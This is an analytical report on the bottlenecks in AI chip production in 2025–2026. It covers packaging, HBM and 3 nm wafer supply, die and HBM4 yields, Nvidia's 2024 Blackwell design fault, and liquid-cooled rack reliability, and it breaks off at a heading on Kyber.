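In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (those made on 3 to 5 nm processes). Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

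To estimate demand, Epoch AI took its figures for chip sales, added inventory held by Nvidia and AMD, and multiplied by the components in each chip. It then compared the results with supply at the time the components were used, weeks before the finished chips shipped. The supply estimates came from different kinds of evidence:

| Component | How Epoch AI estimated supply | Supply available for 2025 chips |
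|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, then scaled up for other manufacturers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |
| CoWoS | Analysts' estimates of monthly capacity | 580,000–625,000 wafers |
| HBM | Micron's estimates of the total market | About $31.6 billion |

The four companies' large share of HBM and CoWoS is only indirect evidence that either is scarce. Both have few uses outside AI, so the four companies would take most of the supply even if there were plenty to spare. Their small share of logic wafers is more informative, because phone and PC makers use the same wafers and AI chip designers could get more by outbidding them, without waiting for a new factory.

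Epoch AI revised the estimates in May 2026, lowering the 2025 shares to about 87% for packaging and 10% for logic, with HBM at about 90%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) also shows that the main shortage moved from packaging to memory during the year. The four designers' shares by quarter were:

| Component | Fourth quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
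|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

These changes are stronger evidence than the annual totals because they fit what suppliers and analysts reported. TSMC almost doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, and stocks of the older CoWoS-S packages built up mid-year while CoWoS-L stayed in short supply. SK Hynix and Micron sold all the HBM they could make. But the quarterly figures are less certain than the annual ones, and part of the rise in the HBM share came from US export controls that cut off Chinese buyers.

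### Whether 3 nm wafers have become scarce too

Logic wafers were easier to get in 2025 partly because Nvidia's Blackwell chips used 5 nm wafers, which were in larger supply than the 3 nm wafers Rubin uses. Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm wafers made up about 37% of the advanced wafers produced in 2025. If the four designers had needed the same number of wafers but made every chip on 3 nm, they would have used about 27% of the 3 nm supply. Doubling their output would have used more than half, leaving much less for them to win from other buyers.

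By late 2026, 3 nm wafers were clearly scarce. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) reported for the trade newspaper DIGITIMES that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it. TSMC's investment is better evidence than supply-chain reports, because the company would lose a lot of money if it were wrong. TSMC usually stops expanding a process once it reaches its target capacity, but for 3 nm it planned three extra factories and then, in October, a fourth. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm.

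The evidence that logic has become the tightest input is mixed. In January 2026, Wei called TSMC's silicon the bottleneck for AI. But in July, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, management said that packaging was still short and that competitors' packaging would help TSMC's wafer business grow. That would be true only if TSMC had more wafers to sell to customers who could get them packaged elsewhere. Epoch AI also expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic, packaging and memory therefore probably each limit some products, and extra supply of one may add few finished chips.

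AI chip designers can still take some wafers from phone makers. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company described demand for consumer devices as weak. But AI is also increasing demand for the ordinary processors that work alongside accelerators in data centers, and those processors need the same advanced wafers.

### How quickly suppliers can add capacity

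TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and press reports. Epoch AI's collection covers 2023 to 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese report, gives a higher estimate for the end of 2026 and a target for 2028. The 2027 figure is market talk reported by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

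| Date | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000, or 130,000 on the higher estimate |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

Capacity therefore grew about seven to nine times in three years, yet demand kept up. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei still described capacity as "extremely tight" in July 2026. The possible price increase reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* is further evidence that the relief in 2025 was temporary. Outside packaging companies are also expanding, and Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes Intel's attempt to sell alternatives to CoWoS.

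Packaging is the easiest of the three inputs to expand quickly. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so a line ordered for an existing building can start within about a year. Adding packaging capacity is also relatively cheap. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% going to advanced wafer processes and only 10–20% to packaging, testing, masks and other items combined.

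A wafer factory takes longer. The extra 3 nm plant in Taiwan that TSMC announced in October 2026 should start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That is quick for a new factory, and TSMC may have begun preparing earlier. In Arizona, where the building was finished and workers were already installing equipment, TSMC expected production to start in the third quarter of 2027. Turning a blank wafer into a saleable chip takes about another half a year, so the new plant in Taiwan is unlikely to supply any accelerators before mid-2028.

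TSMC expected no bottlenecks in its expansion when it raised the budget in July, but by October it described equipment supply as tight. Late equipment could delay all of these dates.

The evidence on HBM expansion is weaker because most of it is in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but that growth reflects changes in price and product mix as well as volume. The clearest sign of a lasting shortage is that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including their lithography machines. In 2024, SK Hynix announced a plant in Indiana costing nearly $4 billion, according to EnkiAI's *AI Supply Chain Meltdown 2026*, but that plant is for packaging memory and does not add to the supply of memory dies.

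### Turning packaging wafers into accelerators

Epoch AI's method for estimating packaging demand also works in reverse:

accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Suppose TSMC processes 100,000 wafers a month, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) gives a yield of 98%. The number of packages per wafer depends on the interposer's area. The study guide *Predict before you read* gives areas of about 2,500 square millimetres for the H100 generation and 4,700 for Rubin. Blackwell's must be at least 2,700, the combined area of its two processor dies and eight memory stacks.

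If the interposers are square and the outer 3 millimetres of a 300-millimetre wafer are unusable, the results are:

| Generation | Packages per wafer | Accelerators a month from 100,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 21 | 2.1 million |
| Blackwell | About 17 | 1.7 million |
| Rubin | 10 | 1.0 million |

Rubin's interposer is 88% larger than the H100's, so 52% fewer accelerators fit on a wafer. Each count could be off by several packages, because real interposers are not exactly square and a small change in size can remove a whole row.

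These totals are for all of TSMC's customers. Nvidia used about 59% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. With the same share of 100,000 wafers, Nvidia could package about 580,000 Rubin chips a month if it made no other chips.

A forecast from the bank UBS, reported by Wccftech, provides a rough check. UBS expected Nvidia to produce 7.4 million GPUs in 2026. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily over the year from 70,000 wafers a month to between 100,000 and 130,000, and Nvidia kept its 59% share, Nvidia would need 11 to 13 packages per wafer to meet that forecast. That is between the counts for Rubin and Blackwell, as expected in a year when Nvidia made both.

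A wafer can provide more computing power even if it yields fewer accelerators. A Blackwell chip averages 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a wafer of 17 provides about 39, compared with 21 from a wafer of H100s. Rubin will provide more per wafer than Blackwell if it is more than 1.7 times as powerful, and Huang promised 3.3 times the GB300's performance per rack. But forecasters will overestimate the growth in computing power if they assume that Nvidia will package as many chips as before and multiply by the new chip's speed.

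### Whether supply commitments shorten the lag

Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026. That is more than seven times the total revenue TSMC expected for the fourth quarter, so the commitments must be spread over several years and many suppliers.

For chips due in the next few quarters, such commitments mostly decide who is served first, because suppliers can't add much capacity in that time. For example, Nvidia, which told investors that it was ordering parts with long lead times early, took most of the new HBM supply in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's HBM use rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while all other buyers together went from roughly $9.6 billion to $10.7 billion. Early orders were only part of the reason, since export controls removed Chinese buyers and Blackwell needed more memory per chip.

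A company can also shorten its own delay by buying parts early. A designer with HBM in stock, for example, doesn't have to wait for it before packaging starts. This speeds up the industry as a whole only if the parts would otherwise have sat unused.

Customer commitments can increase total supply over two years or more. A memory maker is more likely to build a production line if a customer has agreed to buy the output, and more likely still if the customer pays for the equipment. TSMC plans its factories with customers years ahead but does not rely on their orders alone. It told investors in October 2026 that it had sent its own teams to check construction and power at US data centers. TSMC can also choose among buyers, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

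Parts bought early can also end up in chips that nobody is using. At the end of 2025 Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200s, probably for Chinese customers whose purchases still needed export approval. If an H200's interposer is the same size as an H100's, making those chips took about 34,000 packaging wafers, or 9% of Nvidia's total for the year.

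## Manufacturing yields and design faults

The 98% yield Chen reported for TSMC's CoWoS lines covers only one stage of making an accelerator. Factories also lose processor dies on the wafer and memory dies in the stack, and these losses are usually highest when a product is new. They shrink as engineers trace the causes and adjust the process. A design mistake is harder to overcome because every copy of the chip has it, and the designer has to change the chip before the factory can make good ones efficiently. Nvidia's Blackwell had such a fault in 2024, and its first deliveries came at least three months later than promised. In 2026, low HBM4 yields seem to have reduced Rubin's early output without stopping it.

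### Good dies per wafer

A speck of dust or a flaw in a single layer can ruin a die. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the number on each die follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of dies with no defects is

yield = exp(−defect density × area)

If a wafer has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and each die covers 8 square centimetres, slightly less than one reticle, the average die has 0.8 defects. The share of dies with no defects is then exp(−0.8), or about 45%. Halving either the defect density or the die area would raise that to 67%. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any, so this formula often underestimates the yield of large dies.

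Manufacturers can also sell many of the damaged dies. Most of a GPU is copies of one small processing unit, and the manufacturer can switch off a faulty copy. The H100's die has 144 of these units, but the main version of the chip uses only 132. In the illustration above, about 36% of dies have exactly one defect. If 80% of defects land in units that the manufacturer can switch off, accepting dies with one such defect raises the usable share from 45% to 74%, and accepting dies with two raises it to 83%. Nvidia's published speeds already account for the switched-off units, so a forecaster who starts from those speeds should not subtract them again.

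### Losses in assembly

Losses compound when a manufacturer joins many parts. A Blackwell package contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. If attaching each of these ten parts works 99% of the time and one failure ruins the package, about 90% of packages (0.99¹⁰) will be good. If each step works 97% of the time, the share falls to 74%. These rates are illustrative and are not estimates of TSMC's performance. A total yield of 98% would require each step to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

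A failed package wastes the good parts inside it. At a 74% yield, the manufacturer would use about 1,085 HBM stacks to make 100 good Blackwell packages, compared with 800 if none failed. To reduce this waste, manufacturers test dies before packaging them. If TSMC paired untested dies from the earlier example, both dies would be free of defects in only 20% of packages.

The effect of a low yield therefore depends on which part is scarce. A company can make up for bad dies by buying more wafers if they are plentiful, but when memory is scarce, every stack lost in a bad package means fewer accelerators.

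### The Blackwell fault of 2024

Nvidia launched Blackwell in March 2024. On the next earnings call, Huang said that shipments would start in the second quarter, Quartz reported. Nvidia's second fiscal quarter ended in late July. In early August, The Information cited anonymous sources who said that design problems could delay the chips by three months or more. According to Nomad76's summary, *Design Issues May Postpone Launch of NVIDIA's Advanced Blackwell AI Chips*, the sources did not expect large shipments until the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia replied only that production was on track to ramp up later in the year.

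On 28 August Kress confirmed in writing that Nvidia had made "a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, 2024). She said that production would begin to ramp up in the fourth fiscal quarter (late October 2024 to late January 2025) and that Blackwell would bring in several billion dollars in that quarter. Huang added that the chip had needed no functional changes. In October he said that a design flaw had made the yield low and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*, Reuters, 2024).

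Nvidia confirmed that a design fault lowered the yield and that it changed a mask to correct the fault. More specific accounts come from analysts and the press. Patel and colleagues traced the problem to the CoWoS-L package. Its silicon bridges and organic interposer expand by different amounts when heated, so the package can warp. The bridges between the two processor dies must also be placed very precisely, because they carry 10 terabytes of data a second. Patel and colleagues cited rumours that Nvidia had to redesign these bridges, along with the top metal layers of the Blackwell die and the pattern of tiny contacts that connect it to the package.

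Kress's statement supports the part of this account about the GPU die, since a mask change alters the die. It doesn't confirm that the packages warped or that Nvidia redesigned the bridges. The press also credited TSMC with finding the fault, and Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that TSMC found it late in production. Huang publicly credited TSMC with helping to restore the yield. He also said that a Blackwell computer needed seven newly designed chips to enter production at the same time, according to The Fly's *Nvidia says flaw in Blackwell AI chips fixed with TSMC's help*.

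The late discovery is plausible because the samples Nvidia sent to customers in its second quarter worked. A manufacturer can easily find a few dozen good samples even when most of the dies on a wafer fail, and a low yield becomes obvious only when the factory makes parts in large numbers. Working samples are therefore weak evidence that a chip will arrive in volume on time.

### How much time the fault cost

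Blackwell's first revenue shipments came in late 2024, about three to five months after the end of the quarter in which Huang had said they would start. The design fault probably caused most of that delay, but TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity, and Huang's date may have been too optimistic. Nvidia did meet a looser target. Fortune (2024) described the fourth quarter as the late end of an earlier plan to start shipping in the second half of the year.

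The delay looks smaller when measured from launch. A forecaster who expected Blackwell to take as long as the H100 would have been wrong by only a month or two. Nvidia's plan to ship Blackwell within about four months of launch would have been unusually fast.

Once deliveries began, they grew faster than Nvidia had forecast. Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, well above the "several billion" Kress had predicted. The sources who expected no large shipments before 2025 were too pessimistic, unless most of those sales came in January.

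That recovery was too quick for TSMC to have started again from blank wafers after the fault became public. A blank wafer takes at least 24 weeks to become a saleable chip, so wafers started in early August would have produced their first finished chips in mid-January, less than two weeks before the quarter ended. Nvidia may have found the fault some time before the press did. TSMC may also have used the new masks to finish partly built wafers, which would have been possible if the rumours about the top metal layers were right, because the factory adds those layers last.

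Some of the early chips probably came from low-yield production. According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia acknowledged making "low-yielding Blackwell material" to meet demand, which reduced its profit margin. In late October 2024, TrendForce (2024) relayed a report that the corrected chips were about to enter mass production and would ship in early 2025. If the report was right, the Blackwell systems delivered in late 2024 used chips made before the correction.

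Other design faults could cause longer delays. If a fault lies in the transistors, which the factory builds first, the partly finished wafers are useless and the manufacturer has to start again. That would take about half a year on top of the time needed to find the fault, correct the design and make new masks.

The delay also reduced the supply of computing power by less than the missing Blackwell chips would have provided, because Nvidia could sell more of the previous generation, Hopper. Kress expected Hopper shipments to rise in the second half of the fiscal year, and Patel and colleagues expected them to make up for a good part of the shortfall.

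### HBM4 yields in 2026

Rubin's reported yield problem is in its memory and was one of Nomura's reasons for cutting its 2026 estimate. Public figures for HBM4 yields come from unnamed industry sources, and they conflict. The table draws on Tsai and Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly hits 70% yield in HBM4 testing*, TrendForce's *Samsung's HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026), 조's *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (2026), and 杨's *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (2026), which relays a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz.

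| Date | Memory maker | Reported HBM4 yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | SK Hynix | 70%, in pre-production tests | Tsai and Wang |
| February 2026 | Samsung | Below 60% | TrendForce |
| August 2026 | Samsung | 80% | TrendForce |
| August 2026 | SK Hynix | 80% range | TrendForce |
| 6 November 2026 | SK Hynix | Mid-60s | 조 |
| 12 November 2026 | SK Hynix | Above 70% | 杨 |

A new product's yield usually rises after mass production begins. Samsung's rose by more than 20 percentage points in the first six months and reached 80% months ahead of the company's target. The industry generally considers a yield of 80% or more mature, according to Financial News (2026).

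The figures for SK Hynix can't all measure the same thing, unless its yield fell sharply between August and November. Some sources may count only losses from stacking the memory dies, while others also include dies lost on the wafer. If 80% of the memory dies work and 80% of the finished stacks work, the combined yield is 64%. Another difficulty is that SK Hynix reportedly reached 70% in trials in early 2025, well over a year before the press reported that level for its production.

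SK Hynix itself gives no yield figure. On its earnings call of 28 October 2026, it described its yield as fairly stable and the best in the industry across wafer production and stacking combined (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행*). It also said it had raised its yield target and revised its production plan. The company competes with Samsung for Nvidia's orders, so it has a reason to sound confident.

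SK Hynix's production forecasts are more useful because outsiders can check them. The company said that 12-die HBM4 was on schedule with its main customers and would reach full capacity by the end of the year, according to 이데일리's *HBM4 연말 풀캐파 도달…HBM4 12단 공급 진행중* (2026). Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that the company also expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. Neither forecast would make sense if a fault were blocking production.

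In November, after Rubin's $20 billion first quarter, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to roughly 75%, according to EconoTimes. This also suggests that Nvidia doesn't expect memory problems to hold Rubin back for long.

Nvidia seems to be adapting to the shortage, however. In August it reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to supply more HBM4 in stacks of eight dies instead of 12. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) attributes the request to heat, packaging yields and the limited supply of memory. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK Hynix told investors that shorter stacks let customers build more accelerators from the same amount of memory.

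Shorter stacks also have a better yield, because each one has fewer layers that can fail. Suppose that 70% of 12-die stacks work and that every layer carries the same risk. Each layer then succeeds about 97% of the time, and 79% of eight-die stacks would work. Starting with 960 good memory dies, a manufacturer would get:

| Dies per stack | Stacks started | Good stacks | Accelerators with eight stacks each | Memory per accelerator |
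|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80 | 56 | 7 | 288 GB |
| 8 | 120 | About 95 | Nearly 12 | 192 GB |

Nvidia could therefore make almost 70% more accelerators, but each would have a third less memory, so total usable memory would rise by only about 13%. A count of chips or H100-equivalents would reflect the full increase in accelerators but not the reduction in memory per accelerator.

A low yield could explain most of Nomura's 19% cut. If HBM4 were the only limit on Rubin, an HBM4 yield of 65% instead of an expected 80% would lower output by 19%. The match may be a coincidence, since the yield Nomura originally expected is not public, and it also blamed tight packaging capacity and the difficulty of cooling Rubin's racks.

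HBM4 has had qualification problems as well as yield problems. TrendForce reduced its forecast of SK Hynix's share of the HBM4 market partly because of delays in passing customers' qualification tests. A failed qualification can stop a supplier's deliveries to that customer, as a design fault would. Nvidia had no second source for the Blackwell GPU, but it can still buy HBM4 from other suppliers if one fails, so its output falls without stopping.

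### Why faults and low yields need different forecasts

A design fault delays the start of a chip generation's production ramp. A low yield reduces output without delaying the start, and the percentage lost shrinks as the manufacturing process improves.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. A company plans to ship 100,000 accelerators in the first month, 200,000 in the second, and so on, up to 1.2 million in the twelfth. In one case, a design fault delays the whole schedule by three months. In the other, the company had planned on a yield of 80%, but the yield starts at 60% and rises steadily to 80% by the sixth month, much as Samsung's reportedly did.

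| Total shipped after | As planned | Three-month design delay | Low early yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 600,000 | 0 | 490,000 |
| 6 months | 2.1 million | 600,000 | 1.9 million |
| 12 months | 7.8 million | 4.5 million | 7.6 million |

After a year, the low yield has reduced total output by only 2% from the plan, while the design fault has reduced it by 42%. The second figure is close to a worst case, because it assumes that nothing else progresses during the delay. In practice, suppliers can keep building packaging lines and stocking memory while the designer corrects the chip. If the company could return to its original monthly schedule as soon as the fault was fixed, it would lose only the first three months' output, or 600,000 accelerators. Blackwell's strong first quarter suggests Nvidia at least partly caught up this way.

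A forecaster can treat low yield as a discount on early output that fades over two or three quarters. A design fault either happens or doesn't, so two separate scenarios describe it better than an average. If a new generation has a one-in-three chance of a four-month delay, the average delay is a little over a month, but the chip will probably arrive either on time or four months late. Blackwell is the only one of Nvidia's last three generations known to have been delayed by a design fault, so one in three is a reasonable but very uncertain starting point.

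The risk of a design fault falls sharply once a company is delivering finished systems in large numbers, though rack faults can still appear later, as they did with the GB200. Rubin reached that stage in the autumn of 2026. It is therefore more sensible to account for HBM4 yields by cutting Rubin's forecast output by a percentage over the next few quarters than by moving back the start date for the whole generation.

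## Rack assembly and liquid cooling

Before Blackwell, Nvidia's customers mostly bought servers with eight linked GPUs. The GB200 NVL72 links 72 GPUs in one rack, so a leak or a bad cable can stop nine times as many chips. Suppliers had little experience building such racks when production began in late 2024, and leaks, overheating and faulty connections probably delayed peak deliveries until mid-2025. The GB300 and Vera Rubin reused much of the rack and went into service faster.

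### Why Nvidia sells whole racks

Operators divide a large model among several GPUs, which must exchange results for every token they produce. Links inside one machine are many times faster than the network between machines, so a larger machine spends less time waiting for data. SemiAnalysis argued in late 2024 that 72 linked GPUs would answer users faster than an eight-GPU server, handle bigger batches, and have more room for the KV cache, the stored record of each conversation that the model reads at every step. The firm estimated an economic advantage of more than ten times for long chains of reasoning. It made that estimate before most of the racks were running, but the expected gain helps explain why customers accepted a machine that was so hard to build.

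The GPUs have to sit close together because their data travels over copper wires, where signals at these speeds fade within a metre or two. Optical links reach further, but they cost more and use more power.

The NVL72 holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays that connect the GPUs to one another. Each compute tray contains two boards, which Nvidia calls Bianca, and each board pairs one CPU with two GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a compute tray draws up to 6.3 kilowatts and the whole rack 123.6 kilowatts, including power conversion losses. It says most data center racks draw only 12 to 20 kilowatts.

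### How liquid cooling works and fails

Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. The flow of air or water needed to remove it is

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per unit of volume × temperature rise)

Cooling a 120-kilowatt rack takes about 6.7 cubic metres of air per second, or 1.9 litres of water per second, if the air or water can warm by 15°C. The air would have to blow through the entire front of the cabinet at around 18 kilometres an hour, and trays and cables block much of that space. Water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same temperature rise, so narrow pipes are enough.

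The coolant passes through four main kinds of part:

| Part | What it does | How it can fail | What the fault affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plate | Carries coolant through fine channels in a metal block pressed against a chip | Debris blocks the channels, or the plate touches the chip unevenly | One or a few chips |
| Manifold | Distributes coolant to the trays and collects it again | Trapped air or poor balancing leaves some trays with too little flow | Several trays |
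| Quick-disconnect fitting | Lets a technician remove a tray without draining the rack | A worn or misaligned seal leaks | One tray, and any electronics the liquid reaches |
| Coolant distribution unit | Pumps and filters the coolant, and passes its heat to the building's cooling system | A pump or controller stops working | Every rack on the same loop |

Quick-disconnect fittings cause trouble partly because each rack has so many. Each of the 27 trays needs at least one for incoming coolant and one for outgoing coolant, so a rack has at least 54. If each fitting had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking after installation, about 5% of racks would have at least one leak. An operator installing 1,000 racks would have to repair about 50.

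Each compute tray in a GB200 rack has eight fans for the parts that liquid does not cool, so the operator needs cold air as well as coolant.

### What happens when one GPU fails

If each GPU in a 72-GPU rack works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all 72 work at once 93% of the time (0.999⁷²). With 99.5% instead, all 72 work at once only 70% of the time, whereas all eight GPUs in an eight-GPU server would work at once 96% of the time.

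If each GPU works 99.5% of the time, a program that needs all 72 GPUs in a rack can run only 70% of the time. A count of working chips would hardly show this problem, because an average of 71.6 GPUs per rack would be working.

Operators can avoid most of these stoppages by running a model on fewer GPUs and keeping the others as spares. To repair a GB200, a technician pulls out a whole compute tray, so one failed GPU also takes the other three in its tray out of service. It therefore makes sense to count spares in trays:

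| Each GPU works | All 18 trays work (72 GPUs) | At least 17 trays work (68 GPUs) | At least 16 trays work (64 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 93% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.5% of the time | 70% | 95% | 99.5% |

Two spare trays almost eliminate the stoppages but take up 11% of the rack's GPUs. That leaves 64, which is also a convenient number for dividing a model evenly. A forecaster who assumes that every GPU in such a rack serves users will overestimate its output, unless the operator finds smaller jobs for the spares.

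Acceptance tests find weak parts before users depend on them. If 1% of newly installed GPUs were faulty, only 48% of 72-GPU racks would start with no faulty GPUs. If the tests caught nine out of ten faulty GPUs and technicians replaced them, 93% of racks would enter service with none. But about half of the racks would need a repair first, and each repair would delay their use.

These rates are illustrative, and real failures are often not independent. A failed pump or a bad leak can stop a whole rack, including its spare trays, so the operator also needs spare racks.

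### The GB200's first year

In November 2024 The Information reported that Blackwell GPUs overheated when 72 of them ran together in a rack. Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack's design several times, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat, requiring rack redesigns* explains that overheating slows GPUs down and can damage components, and that customers worried they would not have the servers running on time.

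The companies that built the racks gave a more optimistic account. TrendForce reported that Foxconn planned small shipments that quarter and larger ones in the first quarter of 2025, and Quanta said its schedule had not changed. When similar stories appeared again, Taiwanese manufacturers called them speculation, according to Wccftech's *Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues with NVIDIA's GB200 AI Servers*. These companies had an obvious interest in reassuring customers and shareholders.

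In December 2024, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment* warned that shipments might slip to the second or third quarter of 2025 while suppliers made adjustments. TrendForce didn't expect shipments to peak before then, because the rack's high-speed connections and heat output went well beyond market norms.

By mid-2025 suppliers had dealt with enough of the faults to increase production. Engineers told the Financial Times about leaks, software bugs and connection problems between chips, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* attributes to the difficulty of synchronising so many processors. One analyst told the newspaper that Nvidia had not given its suppliers enough time to prepare.

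Judging by Nvidia's revenue, sales of the GB200 and other early Blackwell products probably peaked by April 2025, earlier than TrendForce predicted. Blackwell brought in about $25 billion in the quarter that ended that month. Nvidia's total revenue in the next quarter was about $47 billion, based on the growth Kress gave in *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 already made up perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. If so, the early Blackwell products earned less than $24 billion that quarter.

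Shipments of finished racks probably peaked later than Blackwell revenue. Nvidia supplied complete GB200 boards to the companies that assembled the racks, so it could record a sale before the rack was finished. The analyst who spoke to the Financial Times expected the risk of excess GB200 inventory to ease only in the second half of the year, which suggests that parts had been accumulating. Blackwell revenue also included eight-GPU servers, which didn't have the large rack's problems. TrendForce's forecast for rack shipments was therefore probably about right.

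The rack faults delayed shipments by a few months at most. Foxconn and Quanta had planned to start increasing production in the first quarter, and shipments would normally have peaked some time later even without faults. In 2024 SemiAnalysis listed leaking quick-disconnect fittings among the rack's problems but judged most of the faults minor. The chip's design fault, by comparison, delayed Blackwell's first deliveries by three to five months.

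Tom's Hardware reported in the summer of 2025 that leaks continued even after suppliers were shipping GB200 racks in large numbers. Shipment figures from that period therefore overstate how many racks were ready to use, because they include racks that leaked in the data center.

### The GB300 and the older board

For the GB300, Nvidia first planned a new board, Cordelia, with two CPUs and four GPUs. The Bianca board in the GB200 has one CPU and two GPUs (Saleem, *NVIDIA's Recent Switch To The Bianca Compute Board From Cordelia*). Cordelia also used SOCAMM, a new kind of replaceable memory module. Two suppliers told the Financial Times that they had trouble installing the new board, and Nvidia went back to Bianca. Wccftech blames the memory modules and Nvidia's short product cycle.

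The change seems to have helped. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen GB300 AI servers now in production* relays a DigiTimes report that reusing the board greatly shortened suppliers' learning curve. The GB300 reached customers about five months sooner after launch than the first Blackwell products did, and it soon made up most of the computing power Nvidia shipped.

This is good evidence that reusing a whole design shortens a ramp, but weaker evidence about the board alone. The GB300's GPU was an upgrade of an existing chip and needed no new packaging method, and by mid-2025 suppliers had spent months learning to build the same rack. So even with the Cordelia board, the GB300 would probably have ramped up faster than the GB200. The suppliers' installation problems are the best reason to think it would have ramped up more slowly than it did with Bianca.

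Nvidia accepted more expensive repairs in exchange for an easier start to production. Cordelia would have let operators replace a single failed GPU, but with Bianca they have to replace the whole board, which also carries another GPU and a CPU, both of which may still work.

The GB300 also shows that Nvidia can sell chips before the racks that hold them are finished. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 already accounted for about half of Blackwell revenue by July 2025, but DigiTimes expected large shipments of GB300 servers to begin only in September. If both are right, the revenue came at least a month before most of the servers shipped. A forecaster who uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate when new capacity will be available should allow for that gap as well as the time for installation.

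### Vera Rubin in the same rack

Vera Rubin is a harder test of the idea that reuse saves time. Nvidia kept the Oberon rack design from the GB200 and GB300 but changed nearly everything inside it, including the GPU, CPU, memory and network chips. According to a SemiAnalysis parts list, Nvidia also adopted the SOCAMM modules it had dropped from the GB300.

The largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Nvidia had reported in August that racks were already running at partners including CoreWeave and Google.

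On those figures, the familiar rack cut the time between delivery and use by about a month. Part of that reduction was probably due to the customers, who by then had liquid-cooled buildings and staff trained on Blackwell. These customers are also the most experienced buyers, so smaller companies may take longer. If an operator's fleet grows 2.5-fold each year, bringing each new rack into use a month sooner gives the operator about 8% more working capacity at any given date.

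Reusing the rack had less effect on the earlier stages, because it doesn't speed up wafer production or improve HBM4 yields. Rubin took only a month or two less than Blackwell to get from launch to customers, even though Blackwell had a design fault. Nomura still listed rack cooling among its reasons for cutting its Rubin forecast.

Nvidia is trying to help more manufacturers build these racks. In October 2026 it gave the main Vera Rubin rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) also describes common liquid-cooling and power connections that should simplify assembly and installation. Joe DeLaere, who leads AI infrastructure work at Nvidia, said that the industry's real bottleneck was how fast it could manufacture and deploy AI data centers. But he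 was promoting the designs, and TSMC and the memory makers have given good evidence that chips are scarce too. Any benefit will come in 2027 or later, because manufacturers first have to set up production.

### The reported delay to Kyber

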